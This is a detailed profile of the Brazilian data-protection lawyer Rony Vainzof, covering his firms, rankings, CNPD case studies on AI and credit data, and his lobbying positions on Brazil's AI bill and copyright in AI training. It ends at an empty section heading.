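# Rony Vainzof: digital law attorney and adviser to São Paulo's business federations

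## Who is Rony Vainzof, and how has his law practice developed?

Rony Vainzof is a Brazilian lawyer who practises digital law in São Paulo, mainly data protection, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence governance. He is a founding partner of VLK Advogados, a specialist firm that he and Caio César Carvalho Lima opened in August 2023. Before that he was a name partner at the technology law firm of Renato Opice Blum.

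Alongside his practice, Vainzof works for two business federations. FecomercioSP represents commerce, services and tourism businesses in the state of São Paulo, and Fiesp represents the state's industry. Both are employers' bodies that lobby Congress and regulators but can't make rules themselves. Retailers' loyalty schemes and factories' payrolls both hold personal data, so either federation has reason to want a data protection lawyer. *Rony Vainzof, CIPP/E, CIPM, FIP, CDPO/BR*, an International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile from his years at the earlier firm, lists him as a data protection consultant to FecomercioSP and a director in Fiesp's defense and security department. A profile on the Opice Blum site describes another lawyer from that firm as a member of Fiesp's council for legal and legislative affairs.

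Vainzof has also sat on the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD), which advises Brazil's data protection authority. CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) lists him as a representative of Fiesp and its sister organisation, CIESP. President Lula appointed the council's second group of members, which includes Vainzof, on 25 June 2024. Members from outside government received two-year terms.

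### Digital law and the demand for it

"Digital law" (*direito digital*) is a loose label for legal work involving computers and networks. *Opice Blum, Bruno, Abrusio e Vainzof Advogados Associados Ranking*, a page on a legal recruiter's site, gives the old firm's own list of its work: cyber fraud, digital compliance, data protection, technology contracts, intellectual property and telecommunications. Machado Meyer's profile of Juliana Abrusio, formerly a name partner at the old firm, adds video games, e-sports and start-ups. A digital lawyer may therefore draft software licences as well as defend clients over data breaches, and some of the work is criminal law.

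Much of the recent demand comes from the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Law 13,709 of 14 August 2018), which governs the use of personal data. The law, as published on the site of the port company PortosRio, exempts an individual's private, non-economic use of data and use for purely journalistic or artistic purposes. These narrow exceptions give little protection to a company that keeps records on customers or staff.

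The 2018 law also created the ANPD, the federal authority that regulates and enforces the LGPD, but the government didn't give it a structure until a decree of 26 August 2020, according to Presidência da República's *Edital No. 139/2022* (2022), a call for staff to join the authority. Tech Newsday's *Brazil Launches Its National Data Protection Council* reports that the data protection rules took effect in September 2020 and the ANPD's board followed in October. Companies had a further year to adapt before they faced sanctions.

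By September 2024, the law firm Jones Day (2024) was calling the LGPD and its enforcement agency, the ANPD, "a new area of concern" for anyone doing business in Brazil, in a paper for clients. The ANPD had ordered Meta to stop using personal data from its social media platforms to train AI systems. It had also required organisations to report security incidents to the authority and to the people affected, and had ordered the National Social Security Institute to disclose data breaches publicly. A separate regulation covered transfers of personal data abroad and supplied standard contract clauses for them. These measures give companies questions to ask a lawyer, such as whether they must report an incident or whether a contract with a foreign supplier needs new clauses.

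Gaps in the rules also create work for lawyers. In November 2024 the CNPD approved six priorities to propose for the ANPD's 2025–2026 agenda. One was a definition of "high risk" under the LGPD, which the council thought companies needed to classify their risks with any legal certainty. Another was a set of criteria for recognising codes of good practice, which the law allows for but which still needed regulation. Until the ANPD settles such points, companies have to rely on their lawyers to interpret the statute and judge what the regulator is likely to decide.

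The regulator was first attached to the Presidency and later moved to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security. A decree of October 2023 reflected the move in the council's membership. The regulator is now called an agency, and ANPD's *Voto 3* (2026) refers to a decree of 18 March 2026 that approved its new internal structure.

### At the Opice Blum firm

The start of Vainzof's career is poorly documented. Neither the IAPP profile nor Best Lawyers' *Rony Vainzof* lists his law degree, any further study, his bar admission or the year he joined the Opice Blum firm.

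The firm dates from 1997, according to the recruiter. Vainzof was an established practitioner by 2014, when Best Lawyers, a peer-review directory, first recognised him. His slides *Aspectos criminais do compliance digital*, apparently from August 2016, carry an Opice Blum e-mail address, which places him at the firm by then. They are on the site of the bar association of Mato Grosso, a state in western Brazil. They cover the criminal side of digital compliance, meaning the steps an organisation takes to keep its use of technology within the law. They open with a question about what restrains people ("what are our brakes?"), Maslow's pyramid of human needs and a passage on technology as part of the environment in which children grow up. The slides matter mainly for their date, because he was lecturing on digital compliance about two years before the LGPD existed.

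His standing at the firm shows in its name, which has changed at least three times. The longest version was Opice Blum, Bruno, Abrusio e Vainzof. The firm used it until at least 2020, since an undated biography of Renato Opice Blum at ITechLaw, an association of technology lawyers, calls him chairman of the firm under that name and cites books from 2020. The firm later dropped Abrusio's name. The IAPP profile lists Vainzof as a partner at Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof, which was the firm's name when he left.

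The firm was next called Opice Blum e Bruno. That name appears in a partner's profile on the Opice Blum site and in the legal directory Legal 500's description of where Vainzof and Lima had worked before. The simplest reading is that the firm removed Vainzof's name around the time he left in 2023, although no announcement fixes the date. More recently, the firm has shortened its name again. Best Lawyers' *Renato Opice Blum* lists it as Opice Blum Advogados.

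The firm's work while it bore his name is clearer. Chambers, another legal directory, described Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof as negotiating technology licences, writing opinions on electronic contracts and advising clients on compliance with the LGPD. The firm also advised on data protection officers, who act as go-betweens for an organisation, the people whose data it holds and the ANPD. Chambers also noted its work in disputes.

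The only client named is the cosmetics company L'Oréal. Chambers credits the firm with helping L'Oréal with "Information and Legal Design", a way of laying out legal documents so that ordinary readers can follow them. Nothing ties Vainzof personally to that work.

### VLK Advogados

According to Legal 500, Vainzof and Lima founded VLK in August 2023, and Lorena Pretti Serraglio joined them from Azevedo Sette Advogados that October. Serraglio works on digital law and data protection. The firm's initials match the surnames Vainzof, Lima and Karassawa. Gisele Karassawa is a lawyer at the firm, but Legal 500 names only Vainzof and Lima as founders.

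VLK does nothing except digital law. A later Legal 500 entry divides the practice into six areas:

- ethical governance and data protection
- cybersecurity and incident response
- artificial intelligence
- creative economy and intellectual property
- strategic litigation
- legal design and visual law

Most of this would have been familiar at the old firm. Legal design was already part of the L'Oréal project, and Opice Blum still advertises "Visual Law", documents that use graphic design and plain language, on its site. Artificial intelligence stands out because VLK treats it as a separate practice.

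Much of the firm's work is preventive. VLK advises on where regulation is going, conducts due diligence, and assesses the risks in clients' cybersecurity policies and incident response plans (the instructions a company follows after a breach or an attack). Legal 500 describes Vainzof as the firm's specialist in data protection, cybersecurity and AI governance. Lima maps projects, reviews policies and handles data breaches, while Karassawa concentrates on digital law and on projects that combine legal design with privacy.

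Vainzof's clients often come from finance, retail and telecommunications, according to Chambers, sectors where companies hold personal data on very large numbers of people. Chambers associates him with both compliance and contentious work in data protection, and emphasizes his disputes work in a separate entry on technology law. These directories list none of his cases or clients. This is common in a field where clients may want to keep a breach private, but it means that outsiders cannot judge his practice by its results.

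Clients repeatedly call Vainzof "pro-business" and value his knowledge of the regulator. One told Legal 500 that his "good connections with regulatory bodies in Brazil" made for more assertive legal opinions. Another told Chambers that he "knows everything that is happening at NPD", presumably the ANPD. Neither client gave an example. Still, the remarks fit his other work, since he represents industry on the regulator's advisory council and has good reason to follow the regulator's agenda closely. The council's 2025 report lists four people for the business sector, including Vainzof. He can follow the ANPD's work from this seat, but he has no part in its decisions because the council only advises.

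### Rankings, awards and certifications

Best Lawyers has included Vainzof in its Brazilian list since 2014. It currently recognises him in communications and telecommunications law, information technology law, privacy and data security law, and technology law.

Chambers sorts lawyers and firms into numbered bands, with Band 1 at the top. In the 2025 Brazil guide, Chambers' *VLK Advogados* shows these positions:

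| | Data protection | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Rony Vainzof | Band 3 | Band 3 |
| Caio César Carvalho Lima | Band 4 | Not ranked |
| VLK Advogados | Band 5 | Band 5 |

Vainzof thus ranks two bands above his own firm in both fields. Chambers had placed Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof in Band 3 for data protection, so by this measure he left a higher-ranked firm but kept a strong personal position. VLK was less than two and a half years old at the end of 2025 and had had little time to build a reputation separate from its partners'. Lefosse Advogados, a much larger firm, is also in Band 5 for data protection.

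These rankings measure reputation. Best Lawyers surveys lawyers about others in their own field and region. Chambers cites clients and "market commentators" to explain its view of Vainzof, and most of its entry on him is their praise. Legal 500 also prints client testimonials, which it says are compiled independently of its research team. A lawyer's clients and competitors know things about his work that no public record contains. But satisfied clients are the most likely to give references, and peers more easily remember a lawyer with a busy public life. The rankings are good evidence that Vainzof is well known and well liked in his market, but weaker evidence that he gives better advice than a lawyer ranked one band lower.

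The IAPP profile also lists a Best Lawyers award for lawyer of the year in privacy and data security law, and an award called "Protagonista Brasil, País Digital". It gives no year for either, but it still places him at his old firm, so both probably date from before his time at VLK.

The letters after his name in that profile are IAPP credentials. The CIPP/E covers European data protection law, the CIPM covers running a privacy programme inside an organisation, and the CDPO/BR covers the work of a data protection officer in Brazil. The FIP (Fellow of Information Privacy) is a title for people who hold IAPP certificates and can also show practical experience. Together they are evidence of tested knowledge and some years in the field, but none is a licence to practise law. They are not unusual among lawyers of his kind, since the Opice Blum site lists the same four for another partner at his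 former firm.

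## What has he taught and published?

Vainzof has coordinated two courses and three books on digital law and related subjects. His own views are easiest to follow in four case studies he completed for the CNPD in December 2024 and January 2025. They cover artificial intelligence, credit protection, smart cities and health.

### Courses

A biographical note in FecomercioSP's *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), which he signed as the federation's consultant, lists two teaching posts. He coordinated the postgraduate programme in digital law at Escola Paulista de Direito, a law school in São Paulo. He was also technical coordinator of a short, non-degree extension course on the LGPD at FIA, a business school in the same city.

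The programme at Escola Paulista de Direito was most likely a specialisation course, although IAPP calls it a "Master's program". The Portuguese note uses "Pós-Graduação", which covers both. A specialisation is a taught course of at least 360 hours for graduates that leads to a certificate. A master's (*mestrado*) is an academic degree with a dissertation or other final work, and only programmes that the federal government has evaluated and recognised can award it. A Brazilian lawyer who ran a *mestrado* would normally use that word because it carries more prestige, so "Master's" looks like a loose translation for foreign readers. Running a specialisation course is good evidence of standing among practising lawyers, but little evidence of academic research.

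### Edited books and a study of the courts

By May 2022 Vainzof had also coordinated three books:

- *Data Protection Officer (Encarregado)*, whose title gives the English and Brazilian names for the same job
- *Inteligência Artificial: Sociedade, Economia e Estado* ("Artificial intelligence: society, economy and state")
- *Legal Innovation: O direito do futuro e o futuro do direito* ("The law of the future and the future of the law")

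In Brazilian legal publishing, a book's coordinator is its editor, who recruits the contributors and may also write a chapter. The titles of the books Vainzof coordinated show which subjects he thought lawyers should write about, but the arguments in each chapter are its author's.

IAPP also credits him with a contribution to its publication *The Privacy Advisor*, "Study analyzes how Brazilian courts apply the LGPD". Courts, as well as the ANPD, interpret the law because people can sue over the misuse of their data.

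### The CNPD working group

In October 2024 the CNPD set up its fifth working group, on personal data and economic development, technology and innovation. Vainzof, who held a business-sector seat, coordinated it. In *Dados pessoais para o desenvolvimento econômico, tecnológico e a inovação*, Vainzof, Boava and colleagues (2025) asked how data protection could serve responsible innovation, and how the LGPD legitimises the lawful, secure and ethical use of personal data for economic ends. Their answers were meant to inform a future national data protection policy.

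The question is framed on the assumption that protection and economic use go together. That assumption has a legal basis, since the LGPD lists economic and technological development among its foundations. But with this framing, the group had little reason to ask when the two conflict.

Four of the group's eight members held seats for business or the productive sector, two represented labour, one the Senate and one civil society. The group interviewed nine specialists, six of them from the ANPD, and received submissions from twelve organisations, including associations of software companies, banks, credit bureaus and online advertisers. The labour prosecutors' office and the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana also contributed.

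Members of the group then wrote twelve case studies, four of them by Vainzof. The researchers Verônica Barros and Mateus Lamonica helped him with the two on AI and credit. Both studies review laws, official plans, regulators' decisions and other people's research, and contain no new data, so they depend heavily on which sources he chose.

The group made 38 recommendations. Alexandre Boava, a labour member, dissented from parts of one, which proposed economic and regulatory incentives for good data protection. He opposed tax discounts for certified organisations, priority in public contracts and an annual public ranking, though he would have accepted a ranking that the ANPD ran transparently. He argued that data protection is a fundamental right and that the state shouldn't encourage it with economic rewards. He also expected large companies to get most of the tax benefit.

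### His case for using personal data in AI

Vainzof's AI study, dated 10 January 2025, begins with AI's need for personal data. He writes that many useful AI systems use such data, though not all AI systems do. The federal government's proposed AI plan includes a system to identify pupils at risk of dropping out of school, which could hardly work without pupils' records. Incorrect or biased records produce unreliable models, so he cares about the data's quality as well as its quantity.

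Large language models raise a harder legal question, because developers often train them on text collected in bulk from the internet. Vainzof sets out the view of Hamburg's data protection authority that a developer handles personal data during training, but the finished model doesn't store any. In the authority's account, training breaks the text into small units, converts these into numbers and leaves the model with statistical relations between them.

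The European Data Protection Board took a stricter line in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Vainzof reports both positions and thinks it is unclear which stages of a model's life involve personal data.

Where they do, the LGPD requires a legal ground for using the data. Consent is hard to obtain for text gathered from public websites. Vainzof adds three broader objections to it, all from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank:

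- Nobody can foresee every later use of data at the moment when a person agrees.
- People face so many long notices that they stop reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue.
- One person's refusal can harm others, for example if fraud checks depend on consent.

He sees more promise in "legitimate interest", a ground that lets an organisation use data without consent if it has a genuine reason that doesn't override the rights of the people concerned. The organisation has to weigh that reason against those rights in a balancing test and be open about what it is doing.

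The next obstacle is the LGPD's rule on purpose. An organisation must declare specific purposes for the data it uses and can't later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that people will do with it. Vainzof therefore wants the law read so that it permits future uses compatible with the original purpose. He is equally flexible about the rule that organisations use only necessary data. He thinks a developer should limit personal data to what the model needs to work well, which could still be a lot.

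In exchange, he recommends safeguards such as artificial ("synthetic") training data, filters on what a model produces, impact assessments and regular audits. He warns that overly conservative guidance could hold back AI in Brazil, and calls the European Union's AI Act "considerably bureaucratic" and too prescriptive.

He summarises a good test of this argument, the ANPD's order to stop Meta training AI on personal data. The authority issued it on 2 July 2024 and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. It found signs that Meta had misused the legal basis of legitimate interest. Posts can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, and users who had shared them years earlier had no reason to expect that they would be used to train AI. Meta had also made it too hard to opt out and had given Europeans stronger protection than Brazilians.

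Vainzof acknowledges that legitimate interest can't justify using sensitive data in Brazil. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because anyone who collects posts or web pages in bulk will almost certainly collect some sensitive data, though filtering can reduce the amount. His conclusion recommends legitimate interest without repeating that it doesn't cover sensitive data.

His conclusion also overstates the right to object. He writes that people keep this right when an organisation relies on legitimate interest, but earlier in the study he explains that under the LGPD they can object only if the organisation has broken the law. Vainzof and colleagues restored this condition when they adopted his argument in the group's recommendations. They also adopted his reading of the purpose rule and applied it especially to AI training.

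Isabella Henriques, who took part for civil society, agrees with Vainzof that people often don't understand what they are consenting to. In her study of children's data, she writes that even children who can read can't follow long and technical terms of use. But she emphasizes firm limits, while Vainzof would rely more on balancing tests that companies carry out themselves. She cites a United Nations committee's recommendation to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes, and a UNICEF manifesto that would make companies and governments responsible for protecting children's data.

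The main question is whether a company can fairly weigh its own interest against its users'. The Meta case partly supports Henriques, since the ANPD was also concerned that Meta had no specific safeguards for children. The group did not settle the general disagreement. It asked for extra care in choosing a legal ground when the data concerns children or adolescents, and it wanted governments and companies to assess how their plans would affect young people.

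Vainzof gives the ANPD a strategic role in guiding the use of personal data for AI. Ronaldo Lemos, a law professor who helped create Brazil's main internet law, disagreed. He told the group that the authority should resist becoming the AI regulator, because regulating AI conflicts with its job of protecting data and both would suffer.

### His case for using personal data in credit

The credit study, dated 18 December 2024, argues that lenders who can't tell reliable borrowers from risky ones will charge more or refuse to lend. Better information should therefore make credit cheaper and more widely available, and stop people from borrowing more than they can repay.

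Vainzof's main evidence is the Cadastro Positivo ("positive register"), which a law of 2011 created. Older credit databases concentrated on unpaid debts, while this one also records the bills and loans that people have paid. Enrolment is now automatic, although people can ask to leave. He cites these results:

| Source | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Central Bank | About 41% of registered individuals moved to a lower-risk band |
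| Central Bank | Among people under 30, 59% moved to a lower-risk band |
| Central Bank | Spreads on personal loans fell by 10.4% on average for new borrowers with scores from the register |
| Serasa, a credit bureau | The chance of good-quality credit for people with a bad-debt record rose from 0.5% to 8.5% |
| National association of credit bureaus | 21 million people and businesses became visible to lenders |

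The spread is the difference between what a bank pays for money and what it charges borrowers, so a fall of 10.4% is direct evidence of cheaper loans. The other Central Bank figures are harder to interpret. Vainzof reports that 30% of registered companies moved to a lower-risk band and 20% to a higher-risk one. For individuals he gives only the share who improved, so readers can't tell how many people the register made worse off. The last two figures come from the credit bureaus, which sell this kind of information.

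He then argues for using a wider range of data. One survey estimated that 34 million Brazilians had no bank account or hardly used one in 2021. Such a person may still pay the water bill on time, and a lender who could see those payments would have some evidence of reliability. His table of possible sources, taken from the World Bank, also includes mobile payments, online purchases and psychometric tests.

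The law is more favourable to lenders here than to AI developers. The LGPD has a specific legal ground for credit protection, which the European Union's data protection regulation lacks, so a lender doesn't have to rely on consent or legitimate interest. In 2014, before the LGPD, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled that companies could calculate credit scores without prior consent. They could keep their formulas secret, but if a consumer asked, they had to name the databases they had used so that the consumer could correct mistakes.

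The specific ground covers only non-sensitive data, and Vainzof concludes that credit analysis shouldn't use sensitive data at all. Yet his examples of useful credit services include a company that, by his own description, relies on databases containing sensitive data. He doesn't explain how this example is consistent with his conclusion. His claim that broader and more varied data make credit analysis more accurate is similarly in tension with the LGPD, which requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. A lender could defend almost any new source of data by arguing that it slightly improves the prediction.

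Boava also observed that a score can affect people even if nobody can identify them from the data behind it, because the system still acts on patterns. He recommended that companies and public bodies keep monitoring the effects of such products, however well they had anonymised the data.

Renan Kalil, a labour prosecutor the group interviewed, gave examples of automated decisions going wrong. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms block workers for breaking the terms of use without telling them what they did. Some background checks search by name instead of taxpayer number, so a worker can lose access to the platform because of someone else's record, and may learn the reason only after suing. His examples concern work, but the same article of the LGPD gives people a right to seek review of automated decisions about both jobs and credit. They weaken Vainzof's claim that decisions based on personal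 data are more objective, because that depends on the data being correct and people being able to challenge it.

Vainzof addressed part of this point in the interview, suggesting that enforcing the duty to explain the criteria behind automated decisions should be a priority. The group made this one of its recommendations. The duty still has an exception for trade secrets, so a consumer can correct a wrong entry in a credit database but may never learn how much it counted towards the score.

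### Smart cities and health

Vainzof's two other studies apply similar reasoning to public services. In the one on smart cities, he recommends that public bodies open more of their data, connect their systems, and tell residents clearly how they use personal information. In the one on health, he asks for the national policy to treat the sector as a priority, and gives federated learning as a practical example of how to use sensitive data with less exposure. Each hospital trains an AI model on its own patients' records and shares only the resulting updates to the model, so the raw records never leave the hospital.

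## What has he argued on AI law for FecomercioSP?

Vainzof is FecomercioSP's data protection consultant and has addressed Congress on artificial intelligence under that title. It is unclear when he was appointed, but the earliest dated document that gives him the title is from May 2022, when he was still at the Opice Blum firm. Slides from September 2025 show the title beside a VLK e-mail address, so he kept the role when he changed firms.

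Before that, in 2021, the federation sent Deputy Luisa Canziani suggestions on one of the first AI bills and asked for each sector to write its own rules. It is unclear whether Vainzof worked on the suggestions.

### The 2022 submission

In 2022 a commission of jurists was helping the Senate turn three AI bills into one text. FecomercioSP asked Vainzof for a contribution, which he signed on 4 May. Retailers already used AI to set prices, restock shelves, plan deliveries and answer customers, and he didn't want the law to treat all these uses as dangerous.

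He proposed a broad definition of AI, close to the one in the European Union's 2021 draft, and wanted rules for each sector to make it more specific later. This is a surprising request from a business federation, since a broad definition usually widens a law's reach, but it would burden retailers little if the law imposed few duties on most of the systems it covered.

Those duties would depend on how much harm a system could do and on what matters most in its sector. Vainzof wrote that accuracy is the priority in medicine because mistakes affect people's health. He put the ability to explain a decision ahead of accuracy in credit scoring. He opposed "command and control" rules and bans on particular applications.

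He wanted the law to contain seven governance measures:

- an analysis of the system's impact and risks, with ways to reduce them
- management of the data used to train and test it, including checks for discriminatory bias
- documentation of how it works and how its makers designed it
- automatic records of its operation
- openness about the use of systems that interact with people
- explanations of automated decisions and results
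- security tests, covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Only high-risk systems would have to comply. Good market practice would govern the rest, perhaps with seals to certify their quality.

Vainzof proposed to fill in the details through regulated self-regulation. Industry bodies would write codes of conduct, public authorities could later recognise them, and courts would use them to judge whether a company had complied. The codes could also define which activities were high-risk, which is a weakness in the plan because an industry body would then decide which of its own members the compulsory measures bind. Recognition by a public authority would be some check, but he left it optional.

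### A chatbot and a credit score

Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that an item is in stock. Under Vainzof's plan, the chatbot would almost certainly be low-risk, so the shop would only have to follow market practice. It wouldn't even have to tell customers they were talking to a machine, because that disclosure is one of the seven measures that low-risk systems are exempt from. This is odd, since chatbots are the most obvious case for such a duty.

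Suppose the shop offers credit, and its scoring system rejects a customer who has always paid her bills. If credit scoring counted as high-risk, the shop would have to check the training data for bias, keep records and explain the refusal. She would then have a better chance of finding the mistake. But to win compensation under fault-based liability, she would have to prove that the shop or the system's developer had been careless. A shop that had followed its sector's code would have a good defence even if the score was wrong.

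Vainzof rejected strict liability as excessive. He argued that most AI applications pose a low or medium risk of physical or psychological harm, and that most harm comes from human decisions in building or using a system. He thought it was possible to identify who controlled each stage of development, and noted that only some complex methods are opaque. He wrote that strict liability would discourage investment, and that companies might pass its cost on to consumers without making anyone safer.

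The best argument for strict liability is that even a careful lender's scoring system makes some mistakes, and the lender should bear the loss. The customer didn't choose the system and can't inspect it. The lender profits from it, can insure against claims, and has a reason to prevent more errors if it must pay for all of them. Vainzof's point about passing on costs doesn't defeat this argument, because strict liability is partly meant to spread the loss, with many borrowers paying slightly more so that one doesn't bear it all. His point about investment is stronger. A small company that can't afford insurance might abandon a useful product, although he gave no figures on how often this would happen.

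He also called fault-based liability the "general regime", but Brazil's Consumer Defence Code already makes most suppliers strictly liable for harm from defective products and services, whatever technology they use.

### What the jurists adopted

LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA e preocupação com a proteção de* reports that the jurists' draft became Bill 2338/2023. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023.

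Much of the bill resembled Vainzof's governance plan. It defined AI broadly, imposed duties that rose with risk, and let companies write codes of good practice together. High-risk systems needed documentation, automatic records, tests, explanations and controls on bias. The European draft already contained most of these measures, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he persuaded the jurists.

The jurists disagreed with him on the points that mattered most to business. They put a list of high-risk uses in the bill, including credit scoring, and banned a few other uses. They required transparency about any system that interacts with people, whatever its risk level, so the shop would have to disclose its chatbot. Companies would be strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems. For other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

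### The ten points of 2023

FecomercioSP published a ten-point paper, *Marco regulatório da IA no Brasil*, in August 2023, three months after Pacheco introduced the bill. Its last page credits the federation's council for the digital economy and innovation, with "technical support" from Vainzof. The positions are therefore the federation's. Vainzof presumably agreed with the paper's general direction, but nobody can safely attribute a particular sentence to him.

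The paper calls for a law based on principles, modelled on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. It favours flexible regulation and "soft law", meaning guidance without binding force. A year earlier, Vainzof had warned that a law of principles alone would not ensure proper risk assessment and had proposed the seven measures to address this, but the 2023 paper contains no such list.

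The two positions overlap, because in 2022 he also wanted principles, and in 2023 the federation still accepted "minimum parameters" of governance. The main difference is that under his 2022 position the law would have made specific measures compulsory for high-risk systems, while under the federation's 2023 position it would only supply criteria, and each sector that used AI would assess its own risks.

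The federation said that authorities could punish a company for a wrong assessment made without due care. But it opposed any new system of sanctions, arguing that consumer, internet and data protection laws already have their own and that a company could be punished twice for one act. A company that skipped its risk assessment without breaking any of those laws would then face no penalty. Vainzof's own 2022 warning applies to this gap.

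The federation said it wanted flexibility because of the speed of change, including the arrival of generative AI. The bill was probably another reason, since a business lobby had good cause to ask for less legislation than it would have accepted a year earlier once the Senate was considering a strict and detailed text.

It dropped its request for fault-based liability and asked Congress to keep the existing rules, which include strict liability towards consumers. It also opposed a new AI agency, noting that the ANPD still lacked resources. It proposed that existing regulators supervise their own sectors and that a central body coordinate them.

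The Senate later moved partway towards these positions. A temporary committee considered 197 amendments before approving a new text on 5 December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). Senado Federal's minutes of the committee show that it also set aside the three older bills Vainzof had addressed in 2022. The full Senate passed the new text the following week.

That text drops the special strict liability rule and leaves compensation to the consumer and civil codes, although a judge can shift the burden of proof to the company. Sector regulators keep their roles, with the ANPD as coordinator. The bill kept the list of high-risk uses, against the federation's wishes.

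### His proposal on copyright

The Senate's text also has a section on copyright, which divided the technology and cultural sectors. Artists including the singers Marina Sena and Paula Lima came to the Senate on the day of the vote to support the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais no uso*.

Article 63 of the bill contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Schirru, in *Audiência Pública*, quotes its conditions, which limit it to research, educational or heritage institutions with lawful access and no commercial purpose, so commercial developers can't rely on it. Elsewhere the section requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they use, lets rights holders forbid that use and gives them a right to payment.

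The bill then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies chaired by Canziani, which held hearings from 20 May to 30 September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Vainzof spoke on 9 September.

In his slides for the hearing, *IA generativa e direitos autorais*, Vainzof accepted that human creativity deserves protection and payment. He then warned that strict limits on AI training would raise costs for start-ups, strengthen the largest technology companies and drive AI centres to more permissive countries.

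His legal argument depends on how training works. He argued that a model learns statistical patterns among tokens (words or parts of words) and doesn't store each work. In his example, "king" ends up near "queen" and far from "banana". His argument resembles the view of Hamburg's data protection authority, which he had reported in his CNPD study. He also said that nobody can trace how much one work contributed to a given output.

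He therefore proposed four rules:

- Developers may train on material publicly available on the internet unless the rights holder has opted out.
- Rights holders who opt out may sell licences to developers, directly or through databases.
- Developers must publish summaries of the types of material they use.
- Enforcement of copyright should focus on what a model produces.

He pointed to foreign precedents. The European Union lets companies mine text unless the rights holder objects, and Japan allows protected works to be used for "information analysis" without permission. In a case against Anthropic, a US judge compared AI training with human reading, but also found it unlawful to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library.

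Vainzof cited a three-part test from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice. It allows an unlicensed use only if the use is a special case, doesn't harm the normal exploitation of the work and doesn't cause the author unjustified loss. In his slides, he doesn't apply the test to commercial AI training. The second condition could be hard to meet if developers would otherwise buy licences, or if a model's output competes with the works it was trained on.

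### Can a model hold whole books?

To support his account, Vainzof cited a finding that a GPT-type model stores about 3.6 bits of information in each "little piece". He took this to mean that a model can hold some exact fragments but not whole books.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

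Large models have billions of parameters. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.17 million bits at eight bits per character. If the 3.6-bit figure holds for larger models, their total capacity would be:

| Parameters | Capacity | Novels as long as *The Great Gatsby* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | About 13,000 |
| 70 billion | 31.5 gigabytes | About 116,000 |

Compression would increase these numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of two bits per parameter alongside the 3.6-bit one. Even the lower estimate would leave room for about 7,400 novels in the smaller model, so capacity alone doesn't rule out storing whole books.

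Vainzof could make a better argument from the size of the training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. The model could hold only about one two-thousandth of that, so it can't keep a copy of everything and will retain little of an average text.

But models don't divide their capacity equally. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the real text they tested, but people repeatedly copy and quote famous books on the open internet. This counts against Vainzof's claim that memorisation generally affects only rare content, and it suggests that some of the most commercially valuable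 works are the most likely to be memorised.

Direct tests confirm that some models hold whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model a short passage and measured the probability that it would continue with the book's exact words. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The researchers produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, later obtained nearly complete texts of some in-copyright books from commercial models, though most of their experiments yielded far less.

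Vainzof is therefore right about the typical book, but he is wrong to rule out copies of whole books. The exceptions also weaken his case for concentrating on outputs. If a model contains a copy of a novel, the model itself may infringe copyright even before it produces any output. A German court accepted this argument in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, which was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Controls on outputs are especially weak for downloadable models, because users can run them without the developer's filters.

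### The dispute over payment

The cultural sector wanted to keep the bill's copyright section. Abinee's electronics industry newsletter, *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), lists Roberto Corrêa de Mello, head of the music rights society ABRAMUS, among the speakers invited for 9 September. A week earlier, music industry representatives had asked the committee to keep the section and said they were certain other cultural sectors agreed. Another presentation that day, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* (2025), based the case for authors on the Constitution, which protects their rights as a fundamental guarantee.

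Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, took a middle position. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, he wanted authors to receive fair payment for their part in the commercial value of generative AI, without restrictions on innovation. Another proposal before the committee would give AI companies a tax credit for the protected content they use.

The Senate's text and Vainzof's plan both include summaries and a right to refuse, so they differ mainly on authors who don't refuse. The Senate's text would require a commercial developer to pay those authors, while Vainzof's plan would let it use their publicly available work for free.

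An opt-out favours authors and publishers with the staff to manage their rights. A songwriter who didn't know about the system would get nothing, and opting out later wouldn't remove her songs from a model already trained on them. She would also struggle to check whether a developer had respected her choice, because the summaries he proposes would list only types of material and, by his own account, nobody can trace a single work's contribution. His concern about start-ups is reasonable, though. A company that had to find and pay millions of rights holders might never begin, while a larger rival could afford the licences.

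### The bill in the Chamber

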